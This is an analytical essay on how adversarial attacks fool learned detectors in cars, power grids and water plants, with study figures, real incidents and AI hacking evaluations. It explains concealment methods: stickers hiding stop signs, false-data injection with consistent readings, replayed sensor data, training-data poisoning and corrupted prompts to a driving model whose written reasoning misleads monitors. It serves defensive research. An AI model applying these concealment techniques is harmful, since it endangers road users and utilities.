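Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view, a design feature that earlier researchers had overlooked. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, and C1 never did. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for at most about three seconds after it disappears, so these three cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it.

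Storage changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that a car gets n separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and that an attack fools the detector at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because a single correct reading puts the sign into storage:

P(hidden) = pⁿ

To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once:

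P(faked) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success at each chance (p) | Chances (n) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | almost always |

An attack that succeeds on 90% of single images hides a sign in only about a third of vehicle approaches, but that success rate is more than enough to fake a sign.

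In practice p, the probability that an attack hides the sign in a given frame, varies with distance, and the distance at which the attack works worst matters most. When the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, one of the three methods hid a stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%. When Wang and colleagues allowed for the storage of earlier detections at ordinary urban speeds, their estimate of its success fell to 6.6%. The estimate for the best method fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

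The chances are not independent, since a sticker that works from 20 metres will probably work from 18. This makes hiding easier than the formula implies and faking somewhat harder. But for equally effective attacks, faking is never harder than hiding, because an attack that succeeds at every chance has also succeeded at least once.

The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which probably helped the cars detect the sign. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and one second was enough for C2, C3 and C4 to store a sign, so they had roughly 22 chances. At 25 mph they would have had about four. If the chances were independent, a sticker with p = 0.9 would stay effective through all 22 of them 10% of the time, and through four 66% of the time. Hiding a sign on a real street may therefore be easier than the 6.67% suggests.

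Storage cannot fully explain the failures, because C1 does not store signs and no sticker worked on it, while C2 does store them and was the car that failed. For C2 to miss the stop sign at about 22 chances in each of three runs, the stickers must have worked almost every time. If the chances were independent, the stickers would have to work at each one with a probability of about 99% to give even odds of that result. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the software, so they do not know why C2 was so vulnerable, or why it still recognized speed limits.

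### What a hidden or false sign does on the road

Tests of false signs on production cars fit the formula. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that look to people like logos or street art but that detectors label as signs. They drove two production cars past such posters, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the car away between runs to clear any stored sign. In 97% of runs the display showed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. The cars and methods differ from those in the hiding tests, so comparing this 97% with the earlier 6.67% is not a controlled comparison, but the difference is in the direction expected if cars store the signs they detect. Storage would also make a weak fake more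 likely to register. In separate camera tests at night, a research detector detected a stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. With five independent chances at that rate, the false sign would register at least once 96% of the time.

In both sets of tests, a person drove while the researchers watched a display. A driver who can see the real sign, or can see that a poster is not a sign, can ignore the display. The error is dangerous by itself only in a car that acts on signs automatically.

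Such a car could enter a junction without slowing if a stop sign were hidden from it. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on crossing traffic and on whether the car detects that traffic in time to brake. A hidden speed limit sign is less directly dangerous, but it can leave the car going too fast to stop in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that passes a school at 40 mph instead of slowing to 25 needs about 2.6 times the distance to brake to a stop.

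A false sign can make a car slow down on a clear road, and the danger then comes from behind. Take two cars travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, which puts 28 metres between them. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. By then the front car is slower by

8 × 1.5 = 12 m/s

and the gap has shrunk by 9 metres. The remaining 19 metres disappear in another 1.6 seconds, and the cars collide with a difference in speed of 43 km/h. If the front car slows at 3 m/s² instead, as it might for an ordinary stop, the difference is only 16 km/h when the second driver reacts, and that driver can avoid a crash by braking harder. A false sign is therefore much more dangerous if it triggers emergency braking than if the car treats it as a normal instruction to stop.

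Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while images made by three older methods never made it stop. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. In outdoor camera tests, a detector recognised their false sign from as far as 30 metres, but recognised one of the older images only from about 15 metres, which leaves a car little time to respond.

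Storing positions protects a car only against errors about things that don't move. The software has to keep detecting pedestrians and other vehicles. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a full-size Audi covered in printed camouflage and photographed by six cameras arranged as on a self-driving car. Four research detectors missed the camouflaged car in 42% to 64% of the cases in which they had detected it with normal paint. These misses included cases where the software still drew a box around the car but placed it badly, and the test didn't use the detectors to drive a vehicle. A car might still brake in time if its software misplaced the box only slightly, or if it also had radar.

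### Attacks on learned planners

When a single network turns camera images into driving commands, there may be no separate label for an attacker to change. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four research planners of this general kind. Each planner uses a network to score a fixed list of candidate paths from the camera images, then returns the highest-scoring path without separately checking that it is safe. An attack only needs to raise the score of one bad path above that of the best one.

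The team computed a single patch for each planner, with full access to its workings, and pasted it digitally onto nearby vehicles in recordings of real drives. They did not print the patches. They then counted the scenarios in which the chosen path brought the car too close to a collision, measured by the time remaining before impact:

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
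| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The random patch is an important control because any strange object on the car ahead might disturb a planner. DiffusionDrive's rate of unsafe cases rose by 18 percentage points under attack, and the random patch accounts for only about 2 of them, so most of the effect came from the design of the adversarial patch. Its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 1.3% to 13.6%. GTRS-DP's results barely changed. The unsafe rates of the other two planners roughly tripled, but they were still lower under attack than GTRS-DP's rate without any patch.

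The attack was much more effective when it was not limited to a patch. DiffusionDrive's collision rate reached 38.4% when the team changed every pixel of the front camera's image by up to 3% of its range, recalculating the changes for each frame. To do that on a real car, an attacker would need to intercept the camera feed while the car was driving, and someone with that much access might be able to interfere with the vehicle in other ways.

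These figures describe planned paths, not actual driving. The other vehicles in the recordings follow their original paths regardless of the planner's output, and the planner gets no later frame in which to correct an error. A real car replans many times a second, so it might recover from one bad choice, or that choice might put it in a position that makes the next one worse. A closed-loop test, in which the car's movement changes what it senses next, can show which happens.

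### Driving models that reason in language

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA. Alpamayo takes camera images and a text instruction, writes a short explanation, such as a plan to slow down for the vehicle ahead, and produces a path. The researchers left the images unchanged and corrupted the text by scrambling words, changing capitalization and altering characters.

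In simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the corrupted text pushed the car measurably further off course for a sustained period in 72% of runs with the older version and 48% with the newer one. The older version had only about three or four more collisions with corrupted text than with clean text. Most of these deviations caused no collision, so reading the 72% as a crash rate would badly overstate the danger.

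The team chose the corruptions at random at each step rather than searching for harmful ones, so the closed-loop result is closer to a test of noise, such as a poor speech transcript, than of adversarial error. A search might do more damage. In separate tests without feedback, the researchers let an attacker try up to 100 variants of the text and keep any that worked. This attack changed the older version's written reasoning in about 84% of cases, and a simple filter that corrected spelling and capitals cut this to 43%. Clean text with a malicious instruction had little effect on either version.

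The written reasoning was also a poor indicator of the driving. The explanation often changed while the path stayed much the same, and the path sometimes changed substantially with almost no change in the explanation. A safety monitor that checked only the explanations would miss some of the dangerous runs.

### False data shared between cars

When cars share sensor data, one car can detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry because another has a clear view, but it has to trust the data the other car sends. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the cars and alters its data so that a real vehicle appears up to half a metre from its true position. An error of that size is unremarkable in a single frame, but over several frames the victim car's tracking software interprets the shifts as movement, and its prediction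 software extrapolates that movement into a lane change that is not happening.

The team tested this in a closed-loop simulation with no real cars. In 12 runs, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane seem to be moving into the victim car's path, and the victim car braked on a clear road in nine of them. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h in one second (about 3.3 m/s²), which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

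In another ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attack made it appear out of the way. The attacked car braked late in four of them. When it began to brake, less than 1.5 seconds remained before impact, compared with 2.6 seconds without the attack. In the worst run, the car was still doing 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left. A crash at that speed would be unlikely to kill anyone inside a car, but it could seriously injure a pedestrian. The researchers did not report the same test at higher speeds.

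Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence. It compares the data that different cars supply about the small area around each object close enough to affect the victim's driving. The attacker has to amplify the false data to outweigh genuine data from other cars, and the defence can detect this amplification. It detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs, including those in which the attack failed to change the victim's driving.

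Perfect detection in 22 runs is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as low as 87% at the usual 95% confidence level. On a larger set of recorded drives, the defence caught between 49% and 84% of attacks, depending on the dataset and the perception model, while older defences caught at most about 13%. These figures are for a false alarm rate of 5% on honest data, which would be far too high for a car that checks ten times a second. Two filters that run before this check should considerably reduce the number of false alarms by skipping unimportant objects and those on which the shared data agree with the car's own sensors. The attacker could also amplify less, which would make the attack harder to detect but less likely to work.

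After detection, the car still has to decide what to do. It can ignore the shared data, but then it can no longer see whatever only the other cars could see. Zhang and colleagues regard discarding data without losing that coverage as an unsolved problem.

### Why not just take down the sign?

Someone who wants a car to drive through a junction without stopping can remove the stop sign, which requires no knowledge of the car's software and works against every make. Removal also misleads human drivers, who would have noticed a real sign with stickers on it. In the formula, removal gives p = 1 at every chance. Throwing an object from a bridge is even simpler. A person who wants to cause one crash on an ordinary road would gain little from any of the attacks described here, and most of the stickers tested on production cars would have failed.

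There are three replies of unequal strength. One is that induced errors can happen on a larger scale. This argument is weak for stickers and posters, since somebody has to put up each one, just as somebody has to take down each sign. A poster on the back of a lorry would reach more cars, but only those that follow it. False data sent by radio could in principle reach many vehicles at once.

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles that broadcast their position and speed. One vehicle in five sent false messages, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. Without false messages there were 66 collisions, and with false reports of speed there were 105. In one of those, a stationary car reported that it was doing 166 km/h, and the car behind sped up and ran into it.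 In another run, one car moved off because of a false message and accurately reported its movement, which caused a second car to move off.

Four of the nine groups of attacks produced fewer collisions than normal traffic, and a run combining all nine produced exactly 66. If collisions happened independently, a count of 66 would typically vary by about 8 in either direction by chance, so only the result for false speeds stands out. Even in that run, only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car acting on a false message at the time. Gaber and colleagues ran a single traffic scenario with message security switched off, and disabled the simulator's check on safe following speed in the cars responding to messages. They do not describe the programs that acted on the messages as learned detectors, so their experiment is evidence about false data in general.

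Another reply is that an induced error is easier to deny than a missing stop sign, which is obvious to the next person who knows the junction. Ma and colleagues argue that their posters look like ordinary street art or advertising, break no traffic rule and give nobody a reason to act. In their survey of 121 people, only 21% took the false stop sign for a real one. But only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find it odd. Stored camera images could also reveal the poster to an investigator. False shared data is even harder to deny, because the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study has to be a registered member of the network, and investigators could trace the data to a particular car if the network kept records.

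The most persuasive reply is that many cars run the same software, so an attack that works on one should work on the others. Zhang and colleagues assume attackers can study the perception model in a car they own because other cars typically use the same model. C2's failure with stop signs is a plausible real example, since an attacker with one such car could test stickers in private until one worked.

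The danger from a sticker that makes a detector misread a stop sign depends on how many passing cars are vulnerable and whether they have drivers who can correct the error. Suppose 1,000 cars a day pass a junction and 2% of them are a vulnerable model. The sticker affects 20 cars, all with drivers who can see the sign, whereas removing the sign affects everyone. Now suppose that 30% of the traffic is a fleet of driverless taxis with identical software. The sticker affects 300 cars with nobody to correct them, and human drivers have no reason to report it because they notice nothing wrong. The taxis may have another safeguard, such as a map that records the stop sign. Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands that offer sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the camera is combined with a map or any other source. Those are ordinary cars, though, and a driverless fleet may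 be built differently.

Shared software also makes an error easier to fix. Once a manufacturer knows about a weakness, it can correct every car with one update, whereas a road authority has to replace stolen signs one at a time. Wang and colleagues reported their results to C2's manufacturer for this reason. The danger is therefore greatest before the manufacturer finds out, and how long that takes depends on whether anyone recognises the first few incidents as deliberate.

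Simpler methods are still the more practical way to cause a crash, and the concern about induced errors on the road is mostly about driverless fleets, which are still small. None of these experiments tried the same attack on several driverless cars running the same software. Such a test on a closed track, with dummies in place of people, would show whether a shared weakness makes the attack work across a whole fleet or whether small differences in cameras, position and light make it fail.

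## Whether induced errors can hide danger in power and water systems

To fool a car's camera, an attacker has to alter an object that the camera will photograph as distance and lighting change. Detectors in power grids and water plants mostly receive numbers over a network, so an attacker who gets into that network can set a reading to an exact value and hold it there for hours. The hard parts are getting in and making the false readings agree with all the readings the attacker cannot change.

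### The grid's own consistency check

Every meter on a power grid is slightly wrong, and now and then one is badly wrong. A control centre therefore runs a calculation called state estimation, which takes all the readings together and finds the state of the grid that fits them best. Engineers use the result to work out, for example, whether the grid would survive the loss of a generator. In the simplified linear version, the readings z depend on the state x as follows:

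z = Hx + e

Here e is measurement noise, and H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings the meters ought to give. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. Once the software has found the best-fitting state, x̂, it measures the gap between the actual readings and the ones that state would produce:

r = ‖z − Hx̂‖

If r exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad. This check is not learned from data, but an anomaly detector that reconstructs its inputs works on the same principle.

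Suppose a substation sends power out on two lines. Each line has its own meter, and a third meter measures the total. The lines carry 90 and 40 megawatts, so the third meter reads 130. The first line is overloaded, because it is safe only up to 80. If an attacker changes the first reading to 60, the readings of 60, 40 and 130 do not add up. The best fit is 70 and 50 with a total of 120, each 10 away from its reading, so r = √(10² + 10² + 10²) = 17.3 and the check flags bad data. If the attacker also lowers the total reading to 100, the three readings agree, r is zero, and the control room's estimate no longer shows the overload.

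Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. Let c be the error that the attacker wants in the estimated state. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the best fit moves by exactly c, and

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The gap is the same as before, so lowering the threshold does not help. Any threshold that accepts the genuine readings also accepts the false ones.

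The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change every reading that the error affects. In the example, that means two of the three meters. Securing only the meter for the total would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could move 30 megawatts from the first line's reading to the second's without changing the total. Securing any two meters would prevent it, since two true readings determine both flows. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to falsify the readings of 10 meters to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. They call the attack's requirements strong, because outsiders cannot easily learn how a grid is configured.

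The attack was tested only in simulation, and a wrong estimate does not by itself cause an accident. Protective relays take their own measurements, so false data sent to a control centre would not stop them from disconnecting a short circuit. The harm would come from operators who fail to act or who act on the wrong estimate. Such mistakes can be serious, as they were in Ohio in 2003, when operators without working alarms missed their chance to reduce the load.

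### Learned detectors on the grid

Falsified readings that satisfy the equations may still look unusual compared with the grid's history, for instance if they show demand falling on a cold evening for no apparent reason. The argument for adding a learned detector is that it can compare new readings with past patterns.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that estimates the relevant physical relationships from past measurements, so the attacker needs less prior knowledge of the grid. The researchers tested it against ten learned detectors and the conventional checks, using the more realistic nonlinear model of power flow. They scored each attack by combining how well it avoided detection with how far it shifted the estimated state. The new attack averaged 18.69%, and the best of the other attacks averaged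 5.61%.

Neither figure is a success rate. The result shows that one attack combines stealth and effect better than others. It also weakens the assumption that an attacker must first obtain the grid's configuration, although the attacker still has to control some of the meters. The researchers measured the effect as an error in the estimate and did not simulate a blackout.

Defenders are working on the same problem. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) examines the idea that machine-generated readings may contain too little noise. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) addresses the difficulty that operators reconfigure grids, so a detector trained on one layout has to work on the next.

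### Two water plants built for experiments

Water utilities have good reason not to let researchers attack a plant that supplies a town, so much of the research on industrial detectors relies on two small plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), which engineers from Singapore's water agency helped design, purifies about 19 litres a minute in six stages, including ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. Water Distribution (WADI) pumps water into raised reservoirs, which supply six tanks that represent customers. Both plants have real pumps, valves and controllers.

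The university has also published recordings from them. The SWaT recording contains 51 sensor and equipment values for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The WADI recording covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks.

Most of the experiments described here use the recordings rather than the plants themselves. If a researcher changes a tank level in a file, no pump speeds up in response and no operator checks the tank. Because these tests are not closed-loop, they can show only whether the detector's output changes.

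### Disguising an attack from the detector

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, did both kinds of test. Their target was a published anomaly detector of the kind that compresses and rebuilds its readings. On the WADI recording it flagged 68% of the moments at which an attack was under way, so it missed about a third of them with no disguise at all. The researchers then disguised the attacks in three ways and measured how many of those moments it still flagged:

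| Disguise | Attacker can falsify every reading | Attacker can falsify one controller's readings |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old, normal readings | 7% | 64% |
| Altering readings with full knowledge of the detector | 7% | 12% |
| Altering readings without that knowledge | 31% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every reading can hide an attack by replaying earlier data, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Replaying only some of the readings barely helps, because old readings from one part of the plant don't match current readings from the rest. On a second dataset, from a simulated water network, replaying readings generally raised more alarms than leaving the attack undisguised, unless the replay covered at least 40 of the 43 readings. Specially altered readings avoid this mismatch, and in one case an attacker with full knowledge had to change only four of WADI's 82 readings to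 reduce detection to 12%.

The team then ran the detector on the working plant and disturbed the process five times by manipulating the equipment, for between one and 22 minutes each time. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when the readings were unaltered, and none when the researchers disguised the readings by either method. This is the best evidence in these studies that altered readings can hide a real physical disturbance while it is happening, but it comes from only five short disturbances. The researchers could alter every reading, they simulated the falsification instead of breaking in, and they did not try to damage anything. The detector was also not especially good, raising two ten-minute false alarms in seven undisturbed hours, or about seven a day.

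Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported a stronger result in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their detector predicts the next readings and adds up its errors over time. Using full knowledge of the detector, they altered the SWaT recording and cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84%. SWaT also has fixed rules, such as one that requires a certain valve to be open soon after a tank runs low, and these rules caught 88.12% of the altered data. The researchers then searched for combinations of valve and pump values that satisfied the rules. The resulting data got past the rules and still reduced the detector's accuracy to 39.56%, about 50 percentage points below its original level.

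Accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks. In the final version, the detector still flagged 76% of attack readings, compared with 86% originally, but only 14% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that of every 60 errors, about 57 were false alarms and three were missed attacks. Operators would learn to ignore a detector that raised so many false alarms, which is a danger in itself, but the false alarms do not hide an attack from an operator who still pays attention to its alarms.

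The two accuracy figures are also hard to compare because Jia and colleagues recalculated which readings counted as attacks after altering the data. Judging by their published scores, the share of readings that counted as attacks fell from about 60% to about 12%. A milder test, in which they changed the sensor values by 1% and left the pumps and valves alone, is more informative because that share stayed near 60%. The proportion of attack readings that the detector missed rose from 14% to 47%. They did not investigate whether any of these alterations could help someone break the plant.

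### Fourteen detectors compared

These two studies attacked only a few designs. In *FEVA-ICS* (2026), Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues tested 14 designs, ten on the SWaT recording and four on data from a simulated water network. Their attacker does not know how the detector works but can send it trial readings and see whether it raises an alarm. The attacker can change sensor values, within each sensor's valid range, but not the commands to pumps and valves. Readings that normally rise and fall together must still do so after the changes.

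Ten of the 14 detectors flagged essentially none of the attack readings after alteration. Four of the results, all from SWaT, show how differently detectors can fail:

| Detector | Attack readings flagged before alteration | Attack readings flagged after alteration | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 85% | 0% | 50% |
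| Support vector machine | 85% | 100% | 12% |
| Neural network with smoothed inputs | 85% | 98% | 67% |

The convolutional network was the most accurate detector on unaltered data, but it misclassified every altered reading, labelling attacks as normal and normal operation as an attack. Ghosh and colleagues count the support vector machine as one of two designs that kept some robustness, but its 100% detection rate is misleading. Its accuracy was only 12%, and attacks make up 12% of the data, so it must have raised an alarm at every reading. The network with smoothed inputs did better, catching nearly all the attacks, but its scores imply false alarms on about 37% of normal readings, which no control room could tolerate for long.

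This kind of trial and error may be much harder on a live plant than on a recording. Erba and colleagues ruled it out for an attacker who lacked inside knowledge, because every failed attempt might set off the alarm. An attacker could avoid this by practising on a copy, since altered readings that fool one detector often fool another. Ghosh and colleagues tested readings designed for one detector on a second, and these worked between 74% and 96% of the time for three pairs of detectors, but only 12% of the time for a fourth. In that fourth pair, one detector analysed short sequences and the other analysed single moments, so two detectors that handle time differently may protect each other better than two that differ only in their mathematics.

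The benchmark covers many designs, but its evidence is all of one type. It measures detection scores on stored data, and no water moved.

### Contaminated training data

An attacker might also interfere before the detector goes into service. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on SWaT's normal readings mixed with some attack readings presented as normal. They judged the detectors by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector both catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

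A small amount of contamination in the training data greatly weakened some of the detectors. When the researchers added randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the training data, the F1 score of a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours fell from 0.848 to 0.335. A neural network that rebuilds 30-second sequences, which had scored highest on clean data, fell from 0.881 to 0.440. Four simpler methods lost at most 0.068 with contamination of up to 10%. Adding moderate random noise to normal training readings made little difference to any detector.

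The sturdier detectors performed worse after clean training. One, based on principal component analysis, missed 31% of attack readings and another missed 42%, while the best of the fragile ones missed only 14%. A plant's engineers would therefore choose differently depending on how far they trust their own records, and they cannot determine whether that trust is justified by testing detectors on clean data.

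The damage may be somewhat overstated because Ozbek and colleagues divided the recording at random for all but one of the detectors, so one second of an attack could end up in the training data and the next in the test. A contaminated detector may then have learned a near copy of what it was later meant to catch. Consistent with this, methods that look for the nearest example were affected most. A real attacker would need to insert records resembling an attack that has not happened yet. But the damage could also be understated, because the researchers kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, which a careless or compromised plant might not manage, and did not search for the most harmful records to insert.

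The contamination need not be deliberate. Missing labels or badly merged files could put the same readings in the same place.

### If the attacker is already inside

The concealment studies all assume an attacker who can rewrite a plant's sensor data. Such an attacker can often do damage directly, by stopping a pump or opening a circuit breaker, so deceiving the detector seems unnecessary. A plant whose alarm has been fooled is also in the same position as a plant that never had the alarm, so on this view the learned detector has failed to remove a danger but has not added one.

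The first part is right about fast damage, because a breaker opens in a fraction of a second and no alarm can undo that. It is much less convincing when damage takes time. If an attacker starts to overfill a tank that will overflow in 40 minutes, a detector that averages its readings over five minutes, as the one in the live WADI test did, might raise the alarm after five. If operators then need ten minutes to find and close the right valve, they finish with 25 minutes to spare. An attacker who hides the attack from the detector removes that whole margin, and gains nothing comparable by hiding an attack that is over in a second.

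Intruders also seldom have access to the whole system. Pumping stations can be kilometres from the reservoirs they serve, and controllers in one plant may come from different makers, so an intruder may control only one part. The detector is a real obstacle to such an intruder. In the WADI results, someone who could falsify one controller's readings and replayed old data would have been caught almost as often as someone who made no effort to hide. Altering the readings with knowledge of how to fool the detector removed most of that protection. Fooling the detector therefore helps an attacker most when they have partial access and a slow method of doing harm.

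The second part of the objection depends on how people behave once they have a detector. If a company installs one and changes nothing else, a fooled detector leaves it no worse off than before. But if the company also cuts back on inspections or removes an older alarm, the plant is less safe during an attack than it would have been without the detector. The operator in Tempe relied on software in much this way. None of the studies examined whether plants make similar trade-offs.

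### What attackers hid in three real cases

Stuxnet, the malware that came to light in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Erba and colleagues describe how it changed the centrifuges' speed and falsified the reported readings to avoid detection. It recorded data from normal operation and played them back, deceiving the plant's operators. The deception mattered because the damage built up over months, and the operators could have shut the machines down if they had known the true speeds.

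Stuxnet is good evidence that hiding a physical process can be essential to harming it, but not evidence about learned detectors, since no public account mentions one at Natanz. A learned detector fed the same falsified data might not have helped. In the WADI experiment, a full replay cut detection from 68% to 7%, and Stuxnet's creators would not have needed to know the detector existed. A separate sensor whose data they did not control would have been more useful.

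In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers, which shut the plant down in an emergency, and tried to install their own program on them. They hid the tampering from the plant's engineers by disguising their tool as legitimate software from the controllers' manufacturer. There is no sign that they falsified sensor readings. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. Investigators then discovered the intrusion.

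Triton supports the objection from prior access, because attackers who can reprogram the shutdown system can remove the safety function directly and have no need to mislead a detector that only advises people. Here too, nobody has reported a learned detector, and the controllers follow rules that engineers write.

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine hid very little. In December 2015 they took over operators' computers at three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Some operators watched the cursor move across their own screens. The attackers put their effort into slowing the response, by disabling equipment needed to restore power remotely and by jamming a call centre with calls. A year later, malware cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It included a component meant to disable protective relays, but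 that component apparently did not work. Public accounts of the two attacks describe no learned detector, and in 2015 a detector would only have reported what the operators could already see.

Of these three attacks, only Stuxnet depended on false readings, and none of the attackers is known to have fooled a learned detector. That may be because few plants had one, or because skilled attackers found easier methods. Three cases are too few to tell which.

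Less sophisticated attacks on water systems also suggest why concealment matters. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, collected 30 publicly known cyber incidents at water and wastewater facilities over 11 years. None contaminated the water supply, largely because operators noticed something abnormal and switched to manual control. Some attacks were easy to notice, such as one at a dam in Norway where the intruders tried to enter a setting of 999%. Manual control works as a safeguard only if someone realises it is needed, and a successfully disguised attack would prevent that.

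### Whether access is getting cheaper

The objection that an attacker would first need access to the system depends on access being the difficult part. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, the attackers entered through office computers and then spent months working their way towards the control systems. If AI can do some of that work, more people may be able to gain the access that the concealment studies start from.

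The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks. Its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, represents a company network with stronger security than those in earlier simulations, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

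The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The public cannot use these models without safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that such downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks. Its later tests showed a smaller gap, though it warns that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the best models' most recent jumps.

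A second evaluator, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

Breaking into an ordinary company network seems to be getting much cheaper. This matters for plants because intruders can start in the office network and work towards the controllers, as they did in Ukraine. There would probably also be more intruders who control only part of a system, and detectors hinder these intruders most.

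An intruder in a company network who wants to cause physical harm still has to cross into the network that runs the equipment, learn how that process behaves, and keep the false readings consistent with the true ones until the damage is done. AISI's result does not cover any of these steps. Even the Triton attackers, who had reached the safety controllers, shut the plant down, apparently by mistake.

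## What evidence can show that an induced error will not cause harm

One successful attack is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable. Showing that it is safe is much harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong method. Developers can draw on four kinds of evidence, each with its own gap:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
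| Tests with known attacks | Those attacks fail | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Mathematical proof | No change within a stated bound alters the decision | Larger or different changes, and whether the decision was right |
| Checks against physical law | The readings are consistent with one another | False readings that obey the same laws, and anything without a meter |
| Design that tolerates a wrong output | The error alone cannot cause a particular harm | Harm done by the protective action |

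### Tests with known attacks

A defence can defeat a particular attack without removing the weakness behind it. Suppose a developer protects a camera's classifier by rounding every colour value to one of eight levels. The usual attack calculates how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. After rounding, most tiny changes have no effect, so the attacker can't use the calculation to choose which changes to make, and the attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can do the calculation without it, then check that the finished image still fools the classifier with the rounding in place.

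This second attack is adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The paper also suggests scoring a defence by the best attack on each image. If two attacks each succeed on 20% of images, with no overlap, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40%.

Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly disprove most papers that propose defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it works.

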